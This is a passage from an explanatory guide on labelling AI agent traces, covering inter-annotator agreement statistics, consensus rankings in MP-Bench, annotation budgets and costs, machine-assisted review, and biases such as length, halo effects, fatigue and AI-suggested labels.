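| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 steps, or 80%. That sounds good, but most steps are fine, so two people who marked steps at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

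κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. It can be negative if they agree less often than that.

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. A says faulty 22% of the time and B 18%, so by chance they would both say faulty on 0.22 × 0.18 = 0.04 of the steps. They would both say fine on 0.78 × 0.82 = 0.64. The total is about 0.68, which gives

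κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

In other words, the annotators got only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is because, of the 30 steps in the table that at least one annotator marked as faulty, both marked only 10. That disagreement matters to a developer who wants to know which steps to fix, but the 80% figure doesn't show it.

Kappa also depends on how common the faults are. If the annotators had both labelled the same 40 steps faulty and another 40 fine, and each had labelled 10 steps faulty that the other labelled fine, they would still agree on 80% of the steps. But chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.60.

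The same effect makes it hard to compare kappas from different datasets. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their kappa will be about 0.49 when half the steps are faulty. It will be about 0.26 when one step in ten is faulty, which is closer to a typical trace.

Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how common each label is. For the 100 steps above, AC1 is about 0.71. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a question about completeness in only 11.8% of cases. With raw agreement of about 88%, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. AC1 is higher because it gives more credit for agreement on the common label. When the aim is to find rare faults, agreement on the steps that are fine is less useful, so it helps to publish the whole table,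 or at least the share of marked steps that both annotators marked.

### More annotators, scales and rules of thumb

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who have labelled all the same items. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for a larger group. Researchers tend to use Krippendorff's alpha instead when some labels are missing, when the number of annotators varies from item to item, or when the answers are points on a scale. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

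α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

When annotators score on a scale, alpha can count a 3 against a 4 as a small disagreement and a 0 against a 4 as a large one. Weighted kappa can do the same, but ordinary kappa counts both disagreements equally.

The average of several annotators' grades can be reliable even when the alpha for single annotators is low, because random errors partly cancel out. For grades from 0 to 4, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade and a reliability of 0.802 for the average of a panel. The standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the average of *k* annotators has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one annotator. Starting from 0.571, three annotators would give about 0.80 and five about 0.87. Agreement is evidence that annotators are applying the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. If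 they all tend to prefer longer answers, for example, adding annotators doesn't remove that mistake.

Many researchers interpret kappa and alpha using fixed thresholds. In one popular scheme, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed it in 1977, based on their own opinion. For alpha, a common convention is to rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, but notes in a footnote that many texts require 0.80.

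These thresholds can't be right for every task. The two annotators who are each right 85% of the time would get a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten, so their agreement could count as "moderate" on one form and "substantial" on another. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that the number of annotators and the size of the unit also affect the result, and recommends interpreting agreement in context. It mentions a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication, meaning how well the agreement holds up when researchers repeat the labelling.

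It is also better to calculate agreement separately for each question. In the drug discovery study, annotators agreed most on whether an answer was complete and least on whether it stayed within its scope. An average would not have shown which question needed clearer instructions. The developer of the research assistant might find that experts agree closely on the page reader's figures and hardly at all on the planner's choices.

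### Steps that only one expert marks

In and colleagues designed their dataset, MP-Bench, to record this kind of disagreement. It contains 289 runs from 121 configurations of agents. Magentic-One produced 169 of the runs, averaging 33 steps, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 120, averaging 8. The three experts each labelled every run separately, and the researchers avoided telling them what a correct strategy would look like.

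Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it only about 48% of the time. The figures exclude steps that nobody marked, so they look worse than ordinary percentage agreement would. The 100 steps labelled by A and B show a similar pattern. A and B agreed on 80% of them, but two thirds of the steps that either of them marked were marked by only one.

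In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts having different strategies in mind, like the two analysts who differed over whether to search the web first. This is plausible for planning, but an expert can also miss a mistake on the 25th step of a long log, or be stricter than the others. The instruction to mark every incorrect action probably also led some experts to mark small errors that others didn't think worth recording. In and colleagues don't describe giving experts the same run twice, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from individual experts being inconsistent.

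### Keeping disagreement in a ranking

MP-Bench ranks steps from highest to lowest consensus rate, which is the share of experts who marked the step, and leaves out steps that nobody marked. Developers can start with the mistakes that every expert marked and still see the ones that only one expert marked.

Suppose the three experts label the unlucky run, in which the assistant stops after misreading the 2025 figure. All three mark the misreading at step 7, two mark the planner's decision at step 1 to start with the national statistics office, and one marks the assistant's failure at step 9 to look for a second source. The consensus rates are 100% for step 7, 67% for step 1 and 33% for step 9. If the experts had been asked to agree on one label, they would probably have chosen step 7, and the dataset would not have recorded the planner's decision.

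In and colleagues score an automatic judge by how well its ranking matches the experts', using a measure from search engine research called nDCG. Each step's value is divided by the logarithm, to base 2, of its position plus one, so that the top positions count most. The sum is then divided by the highest sum possible. Using the number of marks as the value, the ideal order of steps 7, 1 and 9 gives

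3 / log₂2 + 2 / log₂3 + 1 / log₂4 ≈ 4.76.

A judge that puts step 1 ahead of step 7 gets 2 / log₂2 + 3 / log₂3 + 1 / log₂4 ≈ 4.39, so its score is 4.39 / 4.76, or 0.92. If step 7 were the only label, the judge's first choice would score zero. Scoring against the ranking gives credit for an answer that two experts would defend, but 0.92 is a high score for a judge that would send the developer to the wrong component first.

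On this measure, which covers the top five steps and gives extra weight to those with many marks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that LLMs had looked bad at this task because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they changed the models and the score as well as the labels. To separate these effects, they would have had to test the same models against both kinds of label.

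The experts' written reasons are harder to rank. MP-Bench has an LLM merge their reasons for each step into one, so the reference text is partly machine-written. MP-Bench repeated the merging with two other LLMs, and the models being tested ranked in nearly the same order.

### Whether to settle disagreements

Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement as a difficulty to overcome, arguing that combining several annotators' views and reaching a consensus brings the labels closer to the actual ground truth. Consensus is also practical, because a developer needs to know what to fix and a benchmark with one answer is easy to score. Other researchers reach one answer by majority vote, or use statistical models that estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the more reliable ones more weight.

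Munir and colleagues, who reviewed work published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose differences are errors to clean up. They argue that a majority vote can erase the views of minorities, and that a dataset can then present the majority's opinion as fact. In one project they describe, changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. They also object to agreement scores, arguing that high scores require researchers to remove annotators or labels that differ.

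That last claim is too strong, because researchers can also raise agreement by asking a clearer question, such as "Does this figure match the cell it came from?" instead of "Was this step bad?" It is also unclear how far the argument about minorities applies to pipelines. Much of the evidence in the review concerns toxicity, safety and identity, where an annotator's own experience matters to the answer, while experts who disagree about a planner usually differ over technical practice. In and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on disagreement concentrated on social questions, and present their work as extending it to technical ones.

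The two camps partly agree on method. Munir and colleagues favour structured discussion in which annotators share their reasons. They cite research on hate speech in conflict zones, where annotators disagreed on up to 71% of cases and discussion among local experts brought out context that a label alone could not convey. Zhang and colleagues' second round was a discussion of this kind, but Who&When records only the conclusion, so readers can't tell which labels all three experts would have chosen and which ones one expert had to argue for.

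A developer who keeps the individual labels can calculate a majority vote or a consensus ranking from them later, so there is no need to choose between these at the start. Individual labels can't be recovered from a consensus label, so the experts should label separately, with reasons, and save their labels before they discuss anything.

The reasons then help the developer decide which disagreements to settle. Two experts who differ over a fact can check the source together, and one will correct their label. When they differ over what the planner should have done, the developer can either keep both labels or choose the approach the assistant should follow, add it to the guidelines and have the experts relabel the planner's steps.

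## What the labels cost

Labels are more trustworthy when annotators work separately, write down their reasons and discuss their labels, but all of this takes paid time. A published price per label often leaves out part of that time. A developer can work out the full cost before starting by adding up its parts.

### A formula for the budget

The cost of a set of labels is roughly

*C* = *N* × (*k* × *m* + *d*) / 60 × *w* × (1 + *f*) / *u* + *T*,

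where *N* is the number of items, *k* the number of annotators per item, *m* the minutes each of them needs, and *d* the extra person-minutes per item for discussion and review. Hourly pay is *w*, *f* is the fee that a recruitment platform adds as a share of pay, and *u* is the share of the work that turns out to be usable. *T* is the fixed cost of recruiting and training annotators.

Suppose the developer of the research assistant wants three experts to mark the faulty steps in 200 failed runs of 20 steps each. The experts in the study by In and colleagues took about 14 minutes per run when runs averaged 8 steps and 31 minutes when they averaged 33. Linear interpolation gives about 22 minutes for 20 steps. If all three experts then discuss three in every ten runs for ten minutes each, discussion adds an average of 9 person-minutes per run. Each run takes 3 × 22 + 9 = 75 person-minutes, so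 200 runs take 250 person-hours.

At $125 an hour, with no platform fee, the 250 hours of labelling cost $31,250. Perhaps one run in ten is unusable because a web page has changed and nobody can check what the page reader saw. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for this raises the cost to about $34,700. A day's training for each expert adds $3,000, so the total is about $37,700, or $189 per usable run. Labelling all 10,000 runs from a single day this way would take 12,500 hours.

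### What published datasets cost

Several research teams have reported how long their annotators worked, but the hours cover different kinds of work. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked the errors that LLM judges had flagged in runs by customer service and data analysis agents. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), annotators decided whether agents that operate a computer through its screen had completed their tasks.

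| Source | What people labelled | Total hours | Person-minutes per item | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failed runs | 84.3 | 27.5 | One expert's label, discussion of uncertain labels and a cross-check |
| In and colleagues | 289 runs | 346 | 72 | Three experts' separate labels |
| Pisupati and colleagues | 225 runs | Not reported | 20 or 30 | Checking flagged errors, mostly by one annotator |
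| Sun and colleagues | 1,019 runs | About 800 | 47 | Three separate labels, senior review of disagreements and a recheck of the hardest runs |
| Yang and colleagues | 3,069 judgements of legal documents | 242 | 4.7 | One lawyer's score or pairwise choice |

Three experts read every run for In and colleagues, each spending about 24 minutes on it, so the total time per run was 2.6 times that in Zhang and colleagues' study. If one expert had read each of Zhang and colleagues' logs at the speeds In and colleagues report, the first round would have taken about 59 hours, leaving 25 hours for discussion and cross-checking. This estimate is rough because some of the logs had up to 130 steps, but it suggests that reviewing labels can take nearly half as long as making them.

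Before the labelling, Sun and colleagues' annotators wrote roughly 1,500 candidate tasks and kept about 800 of them. The 800 hours do not include this work either.

### Longer traces and scarcer experts

Runs with four times as many steps took just over twice as long to label in the dataset by In and colleagues. Some of the work, such as understanding the question, is the same for short and long runs, but annotators may also check long runs less thoroughly. Comparing every step with every earlier one would take 28 comparisons for 8 steps and 528 for 33, and labeling time grew much more slowly than that.

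Difficult traces can take far longer to label. For agents fixing software bugs, Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours per trace from TRAIL, a set of labelled traces, whereas an experienced engineer would need about an hour to do one of those tasks. Failed runs, which most need diagnosis, also tend to take longer to label, since they were markedly longer than successful ones in Sun and colleagues' dataset.

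Expertise affects the cost even more than reading time does, because pay varies more. The crowdworkers in the studies described below earned between $7.50 and about $20 an hour. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited by Snorkel AI, a data company, and $1,000 an hour for those at two large law firms. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. The 22 minutes needed for the research assistant's runs would cost $2.75 at the lowest of these rates, $46 at $125 an hour and $367 at $1,000.

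Yang and colleagues valued their 242 hours at $48,500, though nobody paid that sum because the law firm lawyers worked pro bono. Judging by the two rates, those lawyers worked only about 21 of the hours, but their time accounts for 43% of the value. A developer can therefore save more by reserving the most expensive experts for the few questions that need them than by making everyone work faster.

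The answer format also affects the cost. At $125 an hour, the lawyers' median pairwise choice cost about $4 and their median rubric score about $10. But ranking *n* versions of an answer takes *n* rubric scores or, if the annotator compares every pair, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise choices. Pairwise choice is cheaper for up to five versions. Ranking ten versions takes 86 minutes with 45 pairwise choices, compared with 47 minutes with rubric scores.

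### Simple questions and machine labels

Labeling costs little when an annotator can answer the question from one short text. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a crowdworker can judge whether a passage supports the answer to a search query in 30 seconds, at a cost of $0.10. Checking the research assistant's page reader involves similar questions, such as whether 6.8 appears in the 2025 column. If the 200 runs contain 1,200 such figures, having three crowdworkers check each one would cost $360 at that price.

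LLMs can answer simple questions for much less. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM labels of whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or $0.083 per comment, while GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, cost about $0.001 per comment. The researchers then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to hostile and other comments.

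| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | Macro-F1 across four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |

Three of the four classifiers did better with the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels than with human labels, and one did worse. The researchers had asked GPT-5.2 two questions about each comment, whether it mentioned immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. When they asked a single question instead, classifiers trained on the smaller set of labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower. They had first split the question to help the human annotators, who had barely agreed with each other on a single question in a pilot.

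The price gap is somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Hakimi and colleagues divided the $416 evenly among the comments, but 1,200 comments received three or six human labels and the other 3,800 received one. The six workers gave 8,150 labels in total, so each label cost about $0.05, and the 3,800 used for training cost about $194. More than half of the money paid for labels on the 1,200 comments in the evaluation set, which were needed to show that GPT-5.2's labels were good enough. A quarter of the bill was the platform's fee.

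### Paying for labels that nobody uses

The share of labels that are usable, *u* in the formula, can matter more than the hourly rate. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) asked people whether the word "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Crowdworkers who said they had English-language skills earned £15 an hour, which came to $40.98 per 100 labels. Hartmann used the work of only 18 of the 41, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Labels from students at the local university cost $68.75 per 100. The students were also more accurate, at 80.8% against 68.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

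Hartmann concludes that the students were cheaper per usable label, but that depends on the rejection rule. Hartmann dropped everyone who did worse than chance on questions that required looking up the Reddit thread, then kept the better half of the rest, which discards half the remaining work even if everyone was careful. The rule kept only two of the seven students. Charging the students for rejected work in the same way would put their price at about $241 per 100 usable labels. A developer should choose the rejection rule before collecting labels and apply it to every group.

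A price per label doesn't reflect all the value of human work. The best LLM in the study was right 94.5% of the time, against 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators. But the annotators' comments revealed a contradiction in Hartmann's instructions, which classed "everyone" as plural although it also fit the definition of an unspecified person, whereas the LLMs tended to follow the instructions as written.

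### Labels that go stale

A developer may have to pay for new labels whenever a component changes, since a new model makes different mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' escape rooms, DeepSeek-R1 always made a valid choice of which puzzle to solve next, but it picked the real clue from among the fakes only 46.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 picked the real clue 98.3% of the time but made a valid choice of puzzle only 65.6% of the time. Labels on DeepSeek-R1's traces would contain no examples of the planning mistakes that a developer would need to detect after switching to GPT-5.4.

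If the developer of the research assistant replaces the page reader, the old labels on its steps describe outputs that the new reader may never produce. Labels on other components can become outdated too, because the planner may react differently to the new reader's notes, and a misreading that a later step used to correct may now reach the user. If the developer replaced a model every four months and relabelled 200 runs each time, a year's labels would cost about $107,000.

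A label that records the right answer to a task stays useful for longer than a label that judges one output. The water company's report gives 6.8 for 2025 whichever model reads it, and an expert's list of points that a good answer should contain also applies to any model. It is therefore useful for experts who mark an answer wrong to record the right one too. After a change, the developer can compare the new outputs with the recorded answers and use experts' time for the steps that have none.

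### Sending people the doubtful items

One way to spend less is to have a machine check every item and have people check only those it flags as possibly wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tested this on two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers first checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found that about 42% of the translations in each set were wrong.

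The researchers then had an LLM judge each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain and propose a replacement for any it found unsatisfactory. A reviewer would check the uncertain items first, then those marked incorrect, then those marked correct. In a simulation with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, the reviewer had to check 20% of the FOLIO items and 5% of the MALLS items to bring each dataset to 90% accuracy. If 42.5% of the original translations are wrong, a reviewer checking them in random order would have to check about 76% to cut the error rate to 10% (1 − 0.10 / 0.425 ≈ 0.76).

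Some of that saving comes from the LLM's replacements rather than from better ordering, because they counted towards the 90% even if nobody had looked at them. When Gemma 4 translated every sentence afresh and the reviewer checked the results in random order, reviewing 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS was enough to reach 90%. The simulated reviewer never made a mistake. On a third dataset that was already correct, the LLM's changes introduced errors into up to 5% of the items. Brunello and colleagues advise anyone using the method on new data to check first, on a small sample, that the LLM rarely rejects correct items.

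Ban and colleagues identify uncertain labels by having two copies of an LLM argue, one starting from the position that a passage is relevant and the other that it is not. If they agree within two rounds, the system accepts their label. Otherwise three crowdworkers read the arguments and decide. People judged only 4,056 (3.5%) of the 116,622 passages, at a cost of $506. Having people judge all the passages at $0.10 each would have cost about $11,700.

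On a test set labelled by experts, the debating LLMs scored 95.2% on the cases they settled, with relevant and irrelevant passages weighted equally. A majority vote of three crowdworkers scored 93.8% on the whole set. A method that relied on a single LLM's confidence scored 82.1% when it sent the same share of cases to people as the debate did, and it had to send them half of the cases to do better than the debate. The debate fails when both LLMs agree on a wrong answer, as they did in about 5% of the first-round agreements that the researchers examined. No person would have seen those cases.

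The same risk applies to any system that decides what people see. Pisupati and colleagues saved time by showing annotators only runs in which a judge had flagged an error, so their labels can show how often a flag was wrong but not how many errors the judges missed. Using a classifier's confidence to choose what to review can also miss mistakes. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their mistakes, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence comments would therefore have missed a larger share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

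### Stopping at the first error

An annotator can also save time by stopping at the first mistake in a trace. If each of the research assistant's 20 steps had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the annotator would read an average of (1 − 0.95²⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 13 steps per run, about a third fewer than in the full trace.

Stopping early saves work but leaves fewer labels for the later components. The annotator would reach step 20, usually the writer's, in only 38% of runs, and only when everything before it had gone well, so the developer would learn little about how the writer copes with bad notes. Stopping early also works only for quality labels, because an annotator who stopped at the harmless misreading in step 7 would not see step 11 correct it.

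### Choosing which items to label

Active learning is a more general way to spend a small budget. A classifier trained on a few labels picks the items whose labels are likely to improve it most, people label those, and the process repeats. Hakimi and colleagues tried four versions of this, with up to 530 labels costing $44, and none reliably did better than choosing comments at random. An LLM had already removed the comments unrelated to immigration, which may have left little for active learning to gain, so it might help more with unfiltered data.

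Choosing which examples people label worked better for a narrower purpose, estimating how closely an LLM judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues draw 20 random samples and measure how closely the judge's scores agree with those of several other LLMs on each one. People then label only the sample where this agreement is closest to its level across the whole dataset. On average, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. They calculate that this would save $1,041.67 of expert time on one medical dataset.

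Their estimate is no longer unbiased, unlike one from a random sample. It also relies on the other LLMs differing from the judge roughly as people do, which may not hold if all the models share a preference that people lack, such as one for longer answers.

Runs that a developer picks because they look suspicious contain too many failures to show how often the page reader fails in normal use. Of the 200 runs in the budget, the developer could choose 50 at random from all the assistant's traffic, including successes, and use them only to estimate error rates. The developer can choose the other 150 from the runs where the experts are most likely to find something to fix.

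## How labels are biased, how it shows and what reduces it

Even when the developer chooses runs at random, the labels on them can be wrong. Averaging partly cancels out noise, meaning mistakes that vary from one annotator to the next, but it doesn't reduce bias, meaning mistakes that lean the same way for all annotators.

If all the annotators share a bias *b*, individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ and people make their random errors independently, the average of *n* ratings has an expected error of

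mean squared error = *b*² + σ² / *n*.

If annotators overrate the research assistant's well-written answers by 0.4 points on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error of their average rating is 0.16 + 1 = 1.16 with one annotator, 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36 with five and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 with 25. Adding more annotators can't bring it below 0.16. Seven annotators without the bias would have a lower error of 1/7, or about 0.14.

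On a small budget, noise is often a bigger problem than bias. Five annotators with this bias have a lower total error (0.36) than two without it (0.50). Unell and colleagues make the same argument about estimating how well an LLM judge agrees with people. With few labels, an unbiased estimate can vary so much that it is practically uninformative, so they try to reduce the total error instead.

A shared bias can even raise agreement scores such as kappa, so to find one, a developer needs something from outside the panel, such as a known answer, a second group of annotators, or an experiment that changes one thing that should not affect the label. If annotators overrate every answer by 0.4, the difference between two versions of the writer stays the same, but if they overrate only long answers, the wordier version gets an unfair advantage.

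### Two panels that measured different things

SummEval, a 2021 dataset, contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, one per article from each of 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The dataset's makers found that the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated, and used only the experts' scores.

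*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined how this affects the testing of an LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model. Averaged over the four criteria, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer with access to only one panel would have found the judge useful or rejected it depending on which panel it was.

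The judge's weakness can't explain the gap, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores just as badly, with correlations of 0.006 to 0.072. The crowdworkers weren't scoring at random either, since one crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. On coherence, the reliability of the panel averages (how consistent they would be if a similar panel repeated the work) was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts.

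Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which system wrote the summary and how much on which article it summarised. These are averages over the four criteria:

| Share of variation explained by | Experts | Crowdworkers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system that wrote the summary | 26.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| The article it summarised | 13.0% | 13.6% | 6.2% |

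The crowdworkers responded consistently to something about the article, but their scores did not show which system had done better. They might, for instance, have been scoring how clear or interesting the news story was, in which case five of them would agree with each other without helping a developer choose a summariser. Such scores are reliable, meaning consistent, but not valid, meaning they don't measure what the developer wants to know. Statistical corrections for annotator noise don't help, because they assume that the average score measures the right thing.

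Two familiar biases don't explain the result either. If the crowdworkers had scored every criterion from one general impression of the summary, their overall average should have followed the experts', but the correlation was only 0.068. Their scores also had almost no relation to summary length.

Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the study doesn't show that experts are better annotators. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, which may be why their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. Their alpha was 0.49, so they agreed with each other more than the experts did in the first round. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of judge models and one prompt template. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan checked, only SummEval allowed this comparison summary by summary. In machine translation,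 though, Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently.

The variation test takes little enough work to run before trusting a panel. The developer of the research assistant could have annotators rate answers from several versions of the writer and check whether the version explains more of the variation in ratings than chance would. Even a good panel would fail this test if the versions were equally good, so one of them should be deliberately bad, for example a writer that leaves out half of the planner's questions.

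### Long, fluent and confident text

An answer's style affects which errors annotators notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted language models to write more or less assertively and compared the errors that crowdworkers found with those that experts found. Crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors in assertive answers. An annotator judging the research assistant may therefore accept a confident "water use fell by 11%" but check the same claim when it is hedged.

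Length has a similar effect. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues preferred the weaker document more often than not once the researchers had lengthened it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those people choose, and that controlling for length substantially changes model rankings based on crowdsourced preferences.

People don't always choose the longer answer, however. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, describes 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with people. In 248 of them (59%), people had chosen the concise answer and GPT-4o the long one. The evidence on flattery is also mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which agreeing with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which compared responses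 with versions altered in one respect, people chose the flattering version only about 50% of the time, while LLM evaluators chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. People judging an answer to somebody else's question may have no opinion for it to agree with.

A first check for length bias is to count how often annotators prefer the longer answer. A high share is only a warning, because the longer answers may be better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value thorough explanations with supporting evidence, and that users sometimes ask for detail. A stronger check, the one used on the lawyers, is to rewrite some answers so that only the length changes and see whether annotators' preferences change.

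Correcting for length statistically can do harm for the same reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score outputs. Two length corrections weakened the link between length and score, but also made the models worse at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. It is safer to deal with length while collecting the labels. The developer can set the same word limit for both versions of the writer and have annotators check each figure against its source before they read the prose around it.

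### One impression for every score

Someone who likes an answer may give it high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. SummEval reports that crowdworkers' scores "tend to be similar across quality dimensions even when distinctions exist". Narayanan's figures show a modest effect, with an average correlation between criteria of 0.54 for crowdworkers and 0.44 for experts. Some correlation is natural, since a careful writer tends to be both coherent and accurate, so a developer can't judge the size of the halo effect from the crowdworkers' figure alone.

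A judge's impression of a text can come from information outside it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI models judge literary style, compared a text by the French writer Raymond Queneau with one by an AI, first with the correct authorship labels and then with the labels swapped. Judges tended to praise whichever text was labeled "human-authored", especially for voice, word choice and fit with the genre. The labels had less effect on some other criteria. Queneau's text scored higher for novelty and lower for coherence under either label, though the AI label lowered its coherence score further.

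A developer who tells annotators which answers come from the new version of the assistant risks the same effect. Dietz hides the systems' names because experts might otherwise favour a system that their organisation hopes to deploy. Hiding names doesn't prevent a halo effect from the text itself. To reduce that, annotators can score all the answers on accuracy before scoring any on style. The developer can also include a few answers that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as an elegant report with the wrong percentage. If the report's accuracy scores are as high as its style scores, the annotators are probably basing both on the same impression.

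### Order and fatigue

Annotators' labelling changes as they work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to 1.5 labels at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the three also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on, when agreement fell most steeply. This looks like people repeating a label without thinking.

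Long runs of the same label can also occur by chance. If items arrive in random order, the average run length is about 1 / (1 − Σ*p*²), where *p* is each label's share of all labels. For three equally common labels, that is 1.5. For the research assistant's steps, of which 80% are fine and 20% faulty, it is 1 / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 3.1, so five "fine" labels in a row are weak evidence of a problem. The developer can shuffle each annotator's labels many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

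Hidden repeats test more directly whether annotators are consistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used them in a study where two annotators labelled uses of a common rhetorical device in research papers as annoying or not. Each annotator saw 80 items a second time without warning. One gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches labelled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% for one group of papers, but stayed about the same within each batch. This suggests that the annotator's standard changed between the two days, more than that they got tired.

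Because the items were in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the absolute rates. Random order matters for the research assistant too. If annotators label all of the old version's runs on Monday and all of the new version's on Tuesday, a change in their standards will look like a change in the assistant.

How much fatigue reduces accuracy is less clear. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) found no measured effect to use in its simulation and had to assume one. Shuffling can't remove the effect of fatigue within a trace, because the steps of a run have to stay in order. The pipeline's writer usually acts last, so annotators reach its steps when they are most tired and may label them least carefully. Having a second annotator work backwards from the final answer would show whether late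 steps get more marks when they are read first.

### Suggested labels

Asking annotators to correct a model's labels seems to save time while keeping people in charge. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main experiment, workers tagged 200 quotes from conversations in New York about vaccines and health, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the quote, while others also saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

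The crowd's decisions covered 40% of GPT-4's themes when workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how these appeared on the screen. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't remove the effect. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers accepted rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and a developer might mistake this increase for better labels. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotes, to a tie for second place, with 19.

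The suggestions also inflated the model's test score. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The workers felt more confident with the suggestions, but they weren't faster. They took 54 seconds per quote unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with the suggestions, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

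These themes are open to interpretation, so some workers may have accepted a suggestion because it was as good as their own idea. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that has right answers and closely resembles checking the research assistant's page reader. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that had supposedly come from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

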